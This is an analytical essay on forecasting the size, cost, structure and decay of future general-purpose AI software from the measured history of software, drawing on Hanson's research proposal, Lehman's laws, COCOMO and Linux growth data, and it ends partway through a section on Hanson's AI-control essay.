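# Predicting the features of future general-purpose AI software from the history of software

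## The question and where it came from

People have written software for more than seventy years, and for much of that time engineers and economists have measured how long programs are, what they cost, how often they fail, and how they change as they age. Artificial intelligence (AI) is software too. If AI comes to do nearly all the jobs people now do for pay, will it resemble the software of the past seventy years, and could someone work that out from the historical record before it arrives?

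The question is what features general-purpose AI software will have, which is separate from when it will arrive. The work of Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, gave the question this form. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), he said that human-level AI was probably at least a century away. The AI of 2026 has made that hard to defend, but he could still be right about the programs' size, cost or structure, and each of those has to be checked separately.

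*General-purpose AI software* means software that can do most tasks people do for pay, or is clearly on the way to doing so. Older writing uses "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) or "human-level AI" for roughly the same thing. Hanson's *An Outside View of AI Control* describes a more demanding "AI scenario," in which software does almost all jobs and the humans who still work do so for fun and add little value. The looser definition is more useful for testing forecasts because it includes systems that exist long before all jobs are automated.

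A *software feature* is any property on which one can compare programs. The simplest is size, which can be measured in lines of code for both a fifty-line script and an operating system of tens of millions of lines. Modularity is the degree to which a programmer can change one part of a system without having to change others. An online shop's software is highly modular if the owner can swap the payment provider without changing the catalogue, and has very little modularity if renaming one field in the customer database breaks the invoices. A third feature is how fast a program decays, a process programmers call software rot. Hanson discussed it on the podcast episode *Software Rot & the Economics of Code* (2025), and Scalable Path's *Why Software Eventually Rots and How to Beat the Clock* quotes him as saying, "Large systems that have been modified end up harder to modify." Each addition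 ties more parts together, until another patch takes more work than a rewrite. None of these features depends on what a program is for, so one can use them to compare a payroll system with a chatbot.

Hanson approaches the question with the *outside view*, which forecasts a case from the record of similar past cases and leaves its inner workings aside. The past cases chosen as similar are called the *reference class*. For example, someone who thinks through the steps of a project may expect to finish in a month, while the record of similar projects suggests a year, and the record is usually the better guide. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* accepts this example but doubts that it generalises. It argues that the example teaches people to correct for a bias they already know about, and gives no reason to think that extending past trends can tell anyone what to expect in general. The objection has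 some force here. Deadlines can be forecast from finished projects with known overruns, but nobody has a set of finished general-purpose AI systems to average over. A forecaster has to use ordinary software instead, and the dispute is over whether ordinary software is similar enough.

### The proposal and the grant

Hanson set out the idea in "AI as Software Broad Analysis", a proposal dated 17 May 2015 and addressed to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies. The text survives as an attachment to George Mason University's *Proposal Budget Summary*. Hanson had worked for nine years writing AI software before he became an economics professor. He also had a book in press, *The Age of Em*, about a world run by "ems", or brain emulations, which are computer models that copy particular human brains closely enough to do their work. He now wanted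 to analyze a second route to AI in the same way.

On that second route, human-level AI comes mainly from the continued accumulation of software tools and packages. Hanson assumed that these would show "distributions of cost and value correlations similar to those seen so far" in software practice. He also assumed that no single actor would dominate making or deploying them, which writers on AI call a multipolar scenario. The assumption about cost matters most for forecasting what the software will be like. For example, if broad programs have so far cost more to adapt than narrow ones, a forecaster who accepts the assumption expects that to continue, up to and including software that runs the economy. Hanson distinguished this scenario from brain emulation and from a dramatic breakthrough in the design of minds, and claimed only that it covered "a non-trivial fraction of interesting cases".

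He thought software was easier to forecast than ems in one respect. A partial emulation of a brain is worth little, so he expected a world of ems to arrive suddenly, whereas software is already worth a great deal even though it is well short of human ability. The change to an economy run by software should therefore be easier to see coming, and he planned to spend more of his effort on the transition than he had in the book.

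In the first year of his three-year plan, Hanson would collect the best available models of what software costs and how productive its makers are. Such models relate a program's cost and value to the range of tasks it handles, the number of earlier attempts at the problem and how much its environment varies. They include the cost of testing, extending and adapting code as well as writing it. Where nobody had modelled software, he would borrow a model from a related industry. In the second year he would describe AI systems near the human level using the same parameters, to estimate their costs and value. He singled out their use in engineering similar software, which is the use that matters most if AI systems come to build their successors. The third year was for refining the work, comparing it with the em scenario, and producing publications, talks and perhaps a book. Hanson expected most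 of the work to be qualitative, because he thought formal models were slow and narrow and he first wanted to be sure he had missed no basic consideration.

The money came from Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that grew out of a collaboration between the charity evaluator GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Hanson announced the grant of $264,525 over three years in *AI As Software Grant*, noting that he had never before had support for his work on the future. The George Mason University budget ran from May 2016 to May 2019 and covered a quarter of his time in term, half his summers, an assistant, two conference trips a year and a computer. In July 2017 Open Philanthropy added $12,910 because the university had raised the price of releasing him from teaching. This brought the total to $277,435, the figure given in Open Philanthropy's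 *George Mason University — Research into Future Artificial Intelligence Scenarios* (2016).

The funder, Open Philanthropy, did not share Hanson's picture of AI. *A conversation with Professor Robin Hanson* (2016), its notes from a discussion with him that April, records the disagreement. Open Philanthropy saw some possibility that a few more advances about as significant as deep learning (the training of many-layered neural networks) would solve most of the remaining problems. Hanson thought that the human brain contains many modules with differing structures, and that the more modules a system has, the less a better version of any one of them improves the whole. He argued that unless someone has specific reasons to expect AI development to differ from ordinary software development, the software advances of the past half-century should be the reference point for questions such as how widely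 a single insight applies or how much advantage it gives its developer.

### The challenge of 2016

In the post announcing the grant, Hanson addressed readers who believed that the software that eventually does nearly all jobs better than humans will differ in foreseeable, systematic ways from the software of the past seventy years. He asked them to "express your difference hypothesis as clearly as possible", in terms familiar to software engineers or economists. "It will be truly intelligent" does not meet this condition, but "The cost of adding one more task will fall as the program grows" does, because an engineer could measure that cost in existing programs and then watch for the change.

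Several readers answered Hanson's challenge in the comments on his post, and a few of their answers hold up well. One pointed out that AI was moving towards neural networks, which learn their behaviour from huge datasets instead of following explicit specifications, as older programs do. Such networks are hard to test adequately, so the reader expected engineers to treat more and more software as a black box, judging it by its behaviour, and to find it increasingly hard to reason about.

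Another put the difference in terms of cost. Suppose that a trained system's accuracy grows with the logarithm of the number of training examples, while the cost of preparing the examples grows in proportion to their number. Then accuracy is A = k ln n and cost is C = cn, where n is the number of examples and k and c are constants, so C = c·e^(A/k). Each equal gain in accuracy multiplies the cost by the same factor. If a gain of five points takes ten times as many examples, a gain of ten points takes a hundred times as many and costs a hundred times as much. If every task also needed its own data, AI would be profitable in some areas and not in others for reasons that have little to do with how hard the tasks are for people. This is the kind of answer Hanson had asked for, because it gives a cost curve that someone can check.

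Among the other readers, one thought that deep learning did not differ fundamentally from existing practice. Another said that software has so far been capital, a machine someone uses in place of a calculator or a printing press, whereas a full AI would count as labour. This reader said Hanson would need a theory for the stages in between. A computer science student remembered one of Hanson's earlier posts as resting on assumptions at least a decade out of date, and advised him to publish his key assumptions so that commenters could try to refute them.

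Hanson thought the baseline would be valuable even if it proved wrong, and this part of the project has held up best. He meant to turn the practical knowledge of software engineers into rough "production functions", formulas economists use to relate what goes into making something to what comes out. Putting these into standard economic models would show what happens when an unchanged kind of software slowly takes over the economy. People who expected a different kind of software could then say which part of the description they would change. Open Philanthropy did not necessarily consider his scenario the most likely one, but it expected the project to produce useful data and an example for others analysing other scenarios. Its main worry was that it might later judge the scenario to have been foreseeably very unlikely, for instance because advanced AI turned out to be very different from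 other software, but it thought the risk worth taking.

This defence is limited because a description built from past programs helps people state a difference only if the difference falls on one of its scales. Lines of code and programmer hours are awkward units for a *trained model*, a program whose behaviour comes from numbers (weights) learned from data. Someone who foresaw in 2016 that such models would dominate AI would have had to add new scales before stating the forecast.

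### What the project published

Open Philanthropy hoped the research would lead to a book on the scenario. None had appeared by April 2022, when Hanson was writing a book about alien civilisations, according to the EA Forum's *Robin Hanson*. He discussed AI as software in blog essays, including the one on AI control, where he takes as his baseline that most advanced software will do narrow tasks and that failures to control it will mostly do local harm.

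The closest thing to a research paper from the grant years is a study of job automation. In a September 2019 interview with AI Impacts, Hanson said he had been working on data about the automation of American jobs "for the last few years", though his posts about the study do not mention the grant. *Testing The Automation Revolution Hypothesis* (Scholl and Hanson 2019) used 1,505 expert reports on how automated 832 types of job were between 1999 and 2019, and looked for what predicted the reported levels of automation. Pay, employment and two expert measures of vulnerability to automation explained about 15 per cent of the variation. Twenty-five ordinary job characteristics explained about 55 per cent, and the strongest predictor among them was how far the speed of equipment sets the worker's pace.

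On whether there has been a break with the past, the study found no significant change over its twenty years in the average reported level of automation or in which job characteristics best predicted it. Hanson conceded in *Automation* that if the experts' standards drifted over that period, automation may have risen greatly without showing in the data. He later added a note to *No Recent Automation Revolution*, dated May 2025, saying that, according to Scholl, five more years of data did not change the results much.

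This is decent evidence that a new kind of automation had not yet noticeably changed workplaces by about 2024, but weak evidence about AI software, because the study counts jobs and doesn't measure programs. It cannot show whether the software behind the automation was becoming larger, more modular or quicker to rot. Even if software did change, the effect could take years to show up in reports on 832 occupations.

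### Three ways to use the record

A forecaster can use three methods to predict the features of general-purpose AI software from past software. The first is to assume persistence, which means expecting the new software to have the same *feature distribution* as today's software. A feature distribution is how common each value of a feature is across a stated population of software. The second, *trend extrapolation*, fits a curve to a feature's past values and extends it to predict later ones. The third uses *feature correlation*. The forecaster finds two features that vary together across programs, decides on other grounds how one of them will change, and infers the change in the other.

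Hanson's proposal relies on persistence, but others favour the trend method. Brian Tomasik, on his site Reducing Suffering, calls the continuation of current trends the simplest model of the technological future. His examples are DeepMind's Atari-playing program of 2015, which was more general than earlier programs built for a single game, and OpenAI's language model GPT-2 of 2019, which could translate, summarise and answer questions without training for each task. Based on these, he expects the abilities of AI systems to widen gradually, plausibly with no single jump.

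All three methods fail when there is a *structural break*, a change in the process behind the data that stops the old pattern from holding. Hanson made the same point to AI Impacts: "If the regime would change, then past experience is not relevant." He used "regime" to mean the kind of problems, tools, people and incentives in a field. He thought in 2019 that the regime was still much the same, but some of the readers who had answered him in 2016 already believed that the tools were changing.

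## What has been measured in past software

All three methods start from measurements, and researchers have measured some features of software far more than others. Size has the longest record; engineers were counting modules and lines of code by the 1960s. Hardly anyone has tracked over decades how many kinds of task a program can do.

### Size and growth

The first long study of how a program changes over its life was done at IBM. In 1969 Meir Lehman examined the company's programming process, using data on its mainframe operating system, OS/360. According to *The Evolution of the Laws of Software Evolution* (Herraiz, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2013), IBM kept the study confidential and changed nothing because of it. Lehman had data on the number of modules in each release, the number added and changed, labour, machine time and cost. The figures varied erratically from release to release,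 but when he averaged them, some grew smoothly and others stayed roughly level. In 1974 he turned these patterns into three "laws of software evolution". By 1996 he had eight, and their wording hasn't changed since.

Lehman later limited his laws of software evolution to what he called E-type programs, which carry out a human activity and have to change when that activity does. A payroll system is an example. The laws don't cover a routine that only has to sort a list, because it is finished once it meets its specification. Software that could do most paid jobs would clearly be E-type.

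*Towards a better understanding of software evolution* (Neamtiu, Xie and Chen, 2011) tested all eight laws on nine open-source programs, including the Bash command shell, the SQLite database and the Samba file server. The programs had 705 releases over a combined 108 years.

| Law | Content | Result for the nine programs |
|---|---|---|
| Continuing change | A program in use must keep adapting or become less useful | Held for all nine |
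| Increasing complexity | Complexity rises unless someone works to reduce it | Total complexity rose in all nine; coupling between modules, relative to the number of possible couplings, rose in one |
| Self-regulation | Growth corrects itself, so some releases shrink | Held for seven on both measures used, for two on only one |
| Organisational stability | A project's rate of work stays constant | Held for none |
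| Conservation of familiarity | Growth per release stays level or falls, because developers must keep understanding the code | Held for none |
| Continuing growth | A program keeps gaining functions | Held for all nine |
| Declining quality | Quality falls unless someone works to keep it up | Held for none, judged by defects |
| Feedback system | Feedback among users, developers and managers steers the program | Held for all nine on one measure, for three or fewer on the others |

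Other tests had similar results. Herraiz and colleagues tabulated nine sets of results for open-source software. All nine confirmed continuing change and continuing growth, but eight at least partly contradicted increasing complexity. The exception was a qualitative review of eight projects, with no measurements.

The law of increasing complexity is hard to test because it allows complexity to fall when someone works to reduce it. If complexity falls, a defender can say that someone must have done such work. Neamtiu and colleagues had looked for this work in earlier research and found that programmers rarely set out to simplify code. When complexity did drop, the drop was usually a by-product of a large redesign.

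*The Divine Software Engineering Comedy* (2025), a polemic against the whole field, argues that Lehman drew eight laws from one system and that nobody has found a new one in the decades since. The first criticism is unfair. Lehman based his original three laws on OS/360 alone, but he revised them against other industrial systems, and a research project he led in the 1990s confirmed seven of the eight on commercial software. The second criticism is harder to answer. The two regularities that hold everywhere, that programs in use change and that they grow, give a forecaster little to work with.

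Linux, the operating system kernel that runs most servers and phones, has been the test case for how the growth rate of software changes over time. *Evolution in Open Source Software* (2000), by Michael Godfrey and Qiang Tu, examined 96 versions of Linux and found that its growth was speeding up. They had expected it to slow, because Lehman's laws imply that growth slows as a system becomes harder to understand. Ten years later, *The Linux Kernel as a Case Study in Software Evolution*, by Israeli and Feitelson, used 810 versions and found that the acceleration had stopped at release 2.5, after which growth was linear. The curve seems to have changed because the developers adopted a new release policy at the same time. They had kept a stable branch for bug fixes and a separate unstable branch for new functions, and they began doing both in one branch.

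Later counts allow a rough check of the linear pattern. *The Case for Writing Network Drivers in High-Level Programming Languages* (2019) gives 1.2 million lines of code for Linux in 1999, 6.9 million in 2009 and 17 million for version 4.19, released in 2018. Phoronix's *Linux 7.4 Merge Window Saw Nearly 20k Commits* gives 31.4 million for November 2026. If the counts are comparable, Linux grew by about 19 per cent a year in the first period, 10 per cent in the second and 8 per cent in the third, while the number of lines added per year rose from under 0.6 million to about 1 million and then 1.8 million. This growth is faster than linear but slower than exponential, so either kind of curve fitted to one decade would have mispredicted the next.

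The newest Linux data also include much work done with AI. Phoronix's *The Linux 7.4 Merge Window Is Easily The Largest In Kernel History* counts the commits (packaged changes to the code) that developers merged in the window at the start of each release cycle since 2011. The usual count was 10,000 to 15,000, but it reached 16,267 for version 7.3 and 19,671 for 7.4. Phoronix attributes the increase largely to AI tools. The kernel's growth in lines of code rose much less, from 0.56 million in the 7.3 window, by the counts in ETN's *Linux-ydin paisuu yli 41 miljoonaan riviin*, to 0.59 million in the 7.4 window. Many of the AI-assisted changes are bug fixes, which alter code without adding much.

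Estimates of how fast software grows vary a lot between programs. Hatton, Spinellis and van Genuchten (2016) used a compound annual growth rate, the constant yearly rate that would take a program from its initial size to its final size. Their final paper, *The long‐term growth rate of evolving software* (2017), covers 404 million lines of open and closed code and gives a median growth of 21 per cent a year, or a doubling about every 42 months. *Is Kernel Code Different From Non-Kernel Code?* (2022) found a median of about 7 per cent a year, or a doubling in ten years, for the kernels of the BSD family, a group of old Unix-like operating systems. *Software-Hardware Evolution and birth of Multicore Processors* (2021) repeats figures from Nathan Myhrvold, once Microsoft's technology chief, of 34 per cent a year for Windows NT and 221 per cent for an early web browser. Age probably explains much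 of the difference, since a mature kernel cannot triple in a year as a young program can.

The two largest attempts to measure the growth of all public code contradict each other. Software Heritage is an archive that tries to collect every piece of public source code and stores each distinct file once. Rousseau, Di Cosmo and Zacchiroli (2019), in *Growth and Duplication of Public Source Code over Time*, dated its 4 billion files by their earliest appearance and found exponential growth, very regular from 1999 on, with the number of new files doubling about every 22 months. Dorner, Capraro and colleagues (2020), in *A Replication Study on Measuring the Growth of Open Source*, repeated three older studies on 172,833 projects from the Open Hub index and found exponential growth only until around 2009. The lines added per month peaked at 184 million in April 2013 and had fallen back to their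 2005 level by the end of 2020.

Dorner and colleagues offered two reasons for the conflict. The first is that Open Hub lists collaborative projects with open-source licences, while Software Heritage also includes personal websites, exercises and example code. The second, duplication, is less convincing because Rousseau and colleagues counted only files never seen before, although a copied file with one altered character counts as new. A third reason is the replication's method. To remove outliers, Dorner and colleagues dropped every project-month with more than 553,097 added lines, 708 commits or 26 contributors. This removed 38 per cent of all the lines and, by their own account, all large projects, such as Linux and Kubernetes. If work was moving into big projects with many paid developers, their curve would fall even while the total rose.

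The Software Heritage archive has kept growing, but more slowly than expected from the 2019 fit. It had 17 billion files in January 2024, according to *Source Code Archiving to the Rescue of Reproducible Deployment* (2024), and almost 30 billion in May 2026, according to *Art in Humanity's Code* (2026). It has doubled about every 34 months since 2018. If it had doubled every 22 months, as in the 2019 fit, it would have reached about 90 billion files by May 2026. Some of the growth comes from better coverage, because the archive now collects from far more sites.

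### Cost

The best-known formula for what software costs is Barry Boehm's Constructive Cost Model, or COCOMO. Boehm, an engineer at the American contractor TRW, published it in 1981 after fitting it to 63 finished projects. In its basic form,

effort = a × KLOC^b

where effort is in person-months and KLOC is thousands of lines of code. For small teams on familiar problems Boehm set a at 2.4 and b at 1.05. For software that has to fit tight hardware and operating constraints, such as flight control, he set them at 3.6 and 1.20.

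| Size of program | Effort, familiar problem (b = 1.05) | Effort, tightly constrained (b = 1.20) | Per thousand lines, tightly constrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 lines | 27 person-months | 57 person-months | 5.7 |
| 100,000 lines | 302 person-months | 904 person-months | 9.0 |
| 1,000,000 lines | 3,390 person-months | 14,332 person-months | 14.3 |

When b is above 1, the effort per line rises with program size, whereas at 1 it would stay constant. Ten separate constrained programs of 10,000 lines take 571 person-months in total, while a single constrained program of 100,000 lines takes 904. The usual explanation is that in a larger program more people have to agree on more things and more parts have to fit together. This gives developers a reason to split a large system if connecting the pieces takes less effort than splitting saves, which is 333 person-months in this example.

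The exponent b is less certain to be above 1 than the formula suggests. When Boehm and his colleagues recalibrated the model on 161 newer projects in 2000, they let b range from 0.91 to about 1.23 depending on conditions such as the team's experience and cohesion. Larger programs take less effort per line when b is below 1, so in the recalibrated model the direction of the scale effect depends on these conditions.

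Neamtiu and colleagues report that Juan Fernández-Ramil and colleagues compared estimates from the original COCOMO formula with the recorded effort on 11 large open-source programs, including the Eclipse programming environment and the GCC compiler, and found that they did not match. Fernández-Ramil's team suggested that open-source developers need less effort for a given size. Alternatively, the effort data may be poor, because the team measured effort in committer-months, and a volunteer who contributes one evening's work may count as much as an employee who works all month. The formula estimates human effort and was calibrated on commercial and military projects of the 1960s and 1970s, so projects in which AI writes the code would need at least a new calibration.

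### Structure

In 1968 the programmer Melvin Conway argued that an organisation can only design systems that copy its own lines of communication, an idea now known as Conway's law. The explanation is that two groups that seldom talk have to fix the interface between their parts early and then leave it alone. People who share an office can let their code intertwine because they can easily talk through any problems.

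In *Exploring the Duality Between Product and Organizational Architectures* (2012), Alan MacCormack, Carliss Baldwin and John Rusnak tested whether a product's structure reflects that of the organisation that builds it. They paired products that did the same job, one from a tightly knit commercial firm and one from a loose, scattered community, usually of open-source volunteers. In every pair, the community's product was more modular. In *The Influence of Organizational Structure on Software Quality* (2008), Nachiappan Nagappan, Brendan Murphy and Victor Basili studied component failures in Windows Vista. Measures of the organisation behind a component, such as how many engineers had touched it and how far up the hierarchy their common manager sat, were better predictors of which components would fail than measures of the code.

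Both results are correlations. A volunteer community may only be able to form around a program that is already modular, in which case modularity makes the community possible rather than the other way round. A forecaster who relies on Conway's law first has to forecast how the organisations that write the software will be structured.

Developers can also change a program's structure on purpose. *Research trends in structural software complexity* (2016) describes MacCormack's study of the Mozilla web browser, in which a deliberate redesign reduced the coupling between the browser's parts. Coupling then stayed low as the browser grew. The survey also cites work on 108 small open-source projects in which size and structural complexity changed in different ways over time.

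One structural trend that does seem general is a growing reliance on code written elsewhere. *An Empirical Comparison of Dependency Network Evolution in Seven Software Packaging Ecosystems* (2017) studied seven public libraries of ready-made packages. A package depends directly on the packages its author chose, and indirectly on whatever those need in turn. The ratio of indirect to direct dependencies rose over time in all seven libraries. Programmers also reuse code by copying it. Rousseau and colleagues cite an analysis of over 4 million GitHub projects in which almost 70 per cent of the code consisted of exact copies of whole files, and in their own sample thousands of files each appeared in more than 100,000 commits. The size of a modern program therefore depends heavily on how much reused code is counted, since a web service of 5,000 lines may call on millions of lines that its author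 has never read.

### Lumpiness

Most evidence on whether software improves in a few big advances or many small ones is based on impressions. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel argued in his blog post *Is Software Improving Exponentially?* (2011) that games and scientific computing had advanced enormously while word processors had not. He also quoted a correspondent's figures showing roughly linear progress in data compression over 14 years.

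Progress is easier to measure in algorithms than in other software, because computer scientists can state exactly how many steps an algorithm needs for a problem of a given size. *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* (Yash Sherry and Neil Thompson, 2021) used 57 textbooks and more than 1,100 research papers to trace the history of 113 algorithm families, each being the set of known algorithms for one problem, and calculated how fast the best available algorithm in each family had improved.

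Just under half of the algorithm families had improved little or not at all since the first algorithm. About 14 per cent had improved by more than 1,000 per cent a year on average, generally because someone replaced a method whose running time grew exponentially with problem size with one whose running time grew far more slowly. The share of families that had improved faster than computer hardware rose with problem size, from 18 per cent for inputs of a thousand items to 30 per cent for a million and 43 per cent for a billion.

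The gain from a better algorithm can depend on the size of the problem, as sorting shows. A simple method that compares every item with every other takes about n² steps for n items, and a better one takes about n log₂ n. For a thousand items, the better method takes about 10,000 steps instead of a million, a 100-fold gain. For a million items, it takes about 20 million instead of a trillion, a 50,000-fold gain. The whole gain came at once, and no method that works by comparing items can do fundamentally better, so an average yearly rate of improvement is a misleading summary of this history.

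The survey is good evidence that progress in algorithms comes in jumps within a problem and varies widely between problems. But it covers textbook problems with exact answers, and most of what people pay for in software is not of that kind. There is no comparable survey of user interfaces, databases or accounting packages.

### Decay

"Software rot" can mean two different things. A program can get worse even if nobody changes it, because its surroundings change. Regehr, a computer scientist, lists the causes on his blog: a new compiler exposes a hidden fault, an operating system update breaks an assumption, or attackers discover a class of input that nobody had defended against. Hanson's claim is about the second kind, in which changing a program makes it worse. He applies it to product designs, species and brains as well as programs. In *The Age of Em*, emulated minds become fragile after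 a few centuries of experience, and fresh copies replace them.

In *Would an artificial intelligence "grow old"?* (July 2015), the computer scientist Daniel Lemire disputed Hanson's claim that software stiffens with age, citing the software that runs the internet as a counterexample. Programmers have patched the Apache web server so heavily that its name is a pun on "patchy". Linux began as a tool for one type of personal computer and went on to run phones and supercomputers, with over 20 million lines from more than 14,000 programmers. The Java programming library Lemire used dated from 1998 or earlier and had become more flexible with each update. If old code stiffened, he argued, every start-up would have to rewrite its database before using it. He credited modularity. When a phone makes no sound, the fault is probably in a sound driver of a few thousand lines, so nobody has to search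 the millions of other lines. He also proposed a test. If Hanson were right, one could measure a program's age, and heavily developed software such as Linux would age faster than software that programmers seldom touch, though Lemire believed the reverse.

Hanson answered Lemire almost a year later in *Why Does Software Rot?*, on his blog Overcoming Bias. He divides a system into content, the part people can add to or change without disturbing the rest, and architecture, which is everything else. The more content people fit to an architecture, the harder the architecture becomes to change. He thought Lemire's examples had lasted because their architecture suited a stable problem, so nobody gained by starting again. When a new environment calls for a different architecture, people mostly start again, as did the companies that were replacing Oracle's database for cloud computing. Lemire had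 attributed rewriting partly to young programmers' preference for new code, but Hanson replied that rewriting happens far too often for that to explain it.

The distinction fits Linux rather well. Device drivers, which let the kernel work with particular pieces of hardware, made up 54 per cent of its code in 1999 and 66 per cent by version 4.19, so most of the growth is content in Hanson's sense. One of Lemire's commenters made the same point from the programmer's side, saying that anyone could change an interface in early Linux, but hundreds of drivers and thousands of programmers now rely on it staying the same. Lemire replied that this is a choice, and that Apple breaks old interfaces when it wants to.

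But if "architecture" just means whatever turned out to be hard to change, then Hanson's claim is true by definition and is no use for forecasting. To test it, someone would have to identify the architecture of many programs in advance and record how much work it took to change as each program grew. The available measurements only approximate such a test.

Neamtiu and colleagues found that programmers changed function bodies 15 to 30 times as often as function signatures, the part other code relies on. An earlier study of younger projects found ratios of 3.5 to 15. Interfaces seem to stabilize as programs mature, as Hanson's account requires, but this might also be because developers eventually got them right.

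Measurements of code survival fit both men's accounts. *Faults in Linux 2.6* (2014) traced the lines of Linux 2.6.0, released in December 2003, and found that only 20 per cent were still untouched at the end of the 2.6 series in 2011. At a constant rate, half the lines would be changed in a little over three years. Lemire had guessed as much in answer to a reader, and said that most code he had maintained for years had been rewritten many times. This suggests that the old software he admires has mainly kept its name and design, rather than its original code.

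*Programs, Life Cycles, and Laws of Software Evolution* (Lehman, 1980) reports that about 70 per cent of American spending on programs in 1977 went on maintenance. Neamtiu and colleagues collected estimates that range from 50 to 90 per cent of a program's total cost. These costs are mostly not evidence of software rot, because maintenance here includes adding functions, and people keep adding functions to programs they find useful. A program that its owners abandoned after a year would have a very low maintenance share.

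As software rots, the same amount of change should take more work. *Are We Speeding Up or Slowing Down?* (2023) comes closer to measuring this by timing how long a proposed change takes to pass review and enter the code. In Blender, FreeBSD, LLVM and Mozilla, four long-lived open-source projects, the time did not lengthen as the code grew. Fernández-Ramil's team likewise found that complexity did not slow the growth of the open-source programs they studied. Some testimony points the other way. Another of Lemire's commenters wrote that the telephone switch software at the Canadian firm Nortel grew more brittle as it grew larger, partly because programmers copied whole features and altered the bits they understood. According to the commenter, a director compared repairing it to changing the wheels of a moving lorry.

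In a later Overcoming Bias essay about decay in general, Hanson granted that some designers halt rot, mostly in systems that are small, live in a stable environment or get an extraordinary amount of redesign. Linux, with thousands of contributors who replace most of its code every decade, plausibly belongs in the last group. The two positions are therefore closer than they first appear. Large programs can stay adaptable for decades if enough people keep rewriting them, but it is unclear how much work that takes and how many programs are worth it. The answer would change a good deal if AI made rewriting much less work.

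### What the samples leave out

The evidence that large programs age well comes from programs that survived. Neamtiu and colleagues chose projects with at least five years of releases and active maintenance, which suits a study of long-term evolution but can't show how often programs are abandoned. Linux, Apache and Mozilla also survived. Commercial data have the same bias. *Long Term Trends in Software Development*, published by QSM, a firm that sells cost-estimation tools, draws on more than 14,000 projects since 1980, all "completed and put into production". It therefore leaves out cancelled projects, where size and complexity probably did the most harm.

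Including abandoned programs can also distort a sample. Stefan Koch fitted growth curves to 8,621 open-source projects and found that most grew at a constant or declining rate, as Lehman's laws imply. Herraiz and colleagues point out that two thirds of these had a single developer and that many were abandoned, so their flat curves were counted as support for the laws. Around 40 per cent of the projects, usually the large ones with many contributors, grew at an increasing rate.

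Most of these studies use open-source code because researchers can get access to it, but it is a biased sample of software as a whole. Banks, armies, hospitals and car makers run very large private systems under different pressures, with paid staff, contracts and legal duties. Lehman's laws held up better for industrial software than for open source, which suggests that the difference matters. General-purpose AI software is coming mainly from companies that do not publish how they build it, so we have the least data on the programs most like it.

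Lines of code are a poor unit even where data are plentiful. Articles on Linux 7.2 put the same release at 40.4 million lines (ETN) and 43.9 million (ilSoftware.it's *Linux 7.2 supera 43 milioni di righe*), and OSTechNix got between 42.6 and 43.2 million from three counting tools on a preliminary version. The gap of 3.5 million lines is larger than the whole kernel was in 2001. A bigger problem is that a thousand lines of generated table count the same as a thousand lines of scheduling logic, though the table took a script a second to write and the logic may have taken months. AMD's graphics drivers make up over 6 million of the kernel's lines, according to ilSoftware.it, and a large part of that is automatically generated tables of hardware settings. Linus Torvalds, who leads the project, tells people to ignore these files when judging the size of a release, according to It's FOSS's *Linux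 7.4’s Merge Window is Huge*.

Nobody has followed a broad population of software for even twenty years to measure the range of tasks that programs handle, how much work it takes to add another task, or how fast programs rot. Hanson's picture of many narrow programs depends most on these features. Israeli and Feitelson made a start on measuring the range of tasks by counting Linux's system calls, the distinct requests a program can make of the operating system, but spreadsheets and games have no equivalent unit.

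## Method one: assume that features stay distributed as they are

The persistence method assumes that future AI software will have the same mix of features as today's software, so it requires no theory of AI. The difficulty is in describing today's software. A forecaster has to choose a population, such as all public code or only the programs that companies pay to run, and then decide how much weight to give each program. The weights can be equal, proportional to the money people spend on each program, or higher for recent programs. The probability that an AI program will have a given feature is then the total weight of today's programs with that feature, divided by the total weight of all programs in the population.

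Hanson's 2015 proposal leaves both choices open. In the copy that George Mason University attached to its budget, he assumes that the cost and productivity of AI software will be "typical of some already observed types of software", but he does not say which types. Payroll systems, video games and compilers are all observed types, and a forecaster would make quite different predictions depending on which of them AI software was assumed to resemble.

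An invented example shows how much the weights matter. Suppose an economy runs 1,000 programs, 40 of them started in the past two years, and someone has counted the kinds of task each one handles.

| Scope | Programs | Yearly spending on each | Share of all programs | Share of all spending | Share of recent programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow (up to 10 kinds of task) | 900 | $0.1 million | 90% | 15% | 60% |
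| Middling (11 to 100) | 90 | $1 million | 9% | 15% | 25% |
| Broad (more than 100) | 10 | $42 million | 1% | 70% | 15% |

Forecasters can reach different predictions from the same 1,000 programs, depending on how they weight them. One who counts every program equally will predict narrow AI software, with a 1 per cent chance that a program is broad. One who weights by spending will predict broad AI software, because ten broad programs receive 70 per cent of the money. One who looks only at recent programs will predict mostly narrow software, with a 15 per cent chance that a program is broad.

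The right weighting depends on the question. Counting programs shows what a randomly chosen program will probably look like. Weighting by spending is a better guide to what kind of program will do most of the paid work, which is closer to what people want to know about general-purpose AI. But it favors old, heavily modified software, because maintenance takes at least half the lifetime cost of many programs. Weighting by recency corrects for that, though the shorter the window, the more the forecast just reflects the latest point of a trend.

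The count also depends on where one program ends and the next begins. A spreadsheet is a single program, but accountants, teachers and engineers use it for unrelated jobs, so its scope could be counted as one or as thousands. Nobody has measured scope across a broad population of software, so a forecaster who says that most software is narrow is relying on an impression, probably one formed by counting programs.

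### From narrow software to local failures

Hanson used the method to reach a conclusion about safety in his 2017 essay on AI control. He had argued for years against "foom", the idea that one AI could improve itself so quickly that it overtakes everyone else, and some people had complained to him privately that he ignored worries about AI that don't depend on foom. So he described a world with no foom, no brain emulations and little war, in which software does nearly all jobs.

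Hanson assumes that in a world without foom, innovation is about as lumpy as it is now, with a similar mix of big and small advances. He treats foom as the result of very lumpy innovation, so ruling out foom more or less implies this assumption. Anyone who expects AI progress to be very lumpy can reject the premise, and the essay sets that case aside at the start.

He then says that most innovation today consists of small contributions, and that large ones account for only a small fraction of the total value. An industry may see a modest lump in innovation, but a whole economic sector doesn't. Firms and cities grow large for other reasons, such as economies of scale and networks that are worth more when more people join. He also expects jobs, firms, professions and nations to remain recognisable, because he takes Conway's law as a sign that organisations shape software more than software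 shapes them.

Hanson expects narrow software because of how software differs from the human brain. Brains come in one standard size, and each can do a task, work out how to do it better and decide which task to do next. Hanson calls the last two "meta-tasks". Assembly line workers do many meta-tasks on the side because their brains are already capable of them. Software has no standard size, so he expects developers to split up the work, with one program driving the lorry and a very different one deciding where lorries should go. Most jobs are narrow once the meta-tasks are removed.

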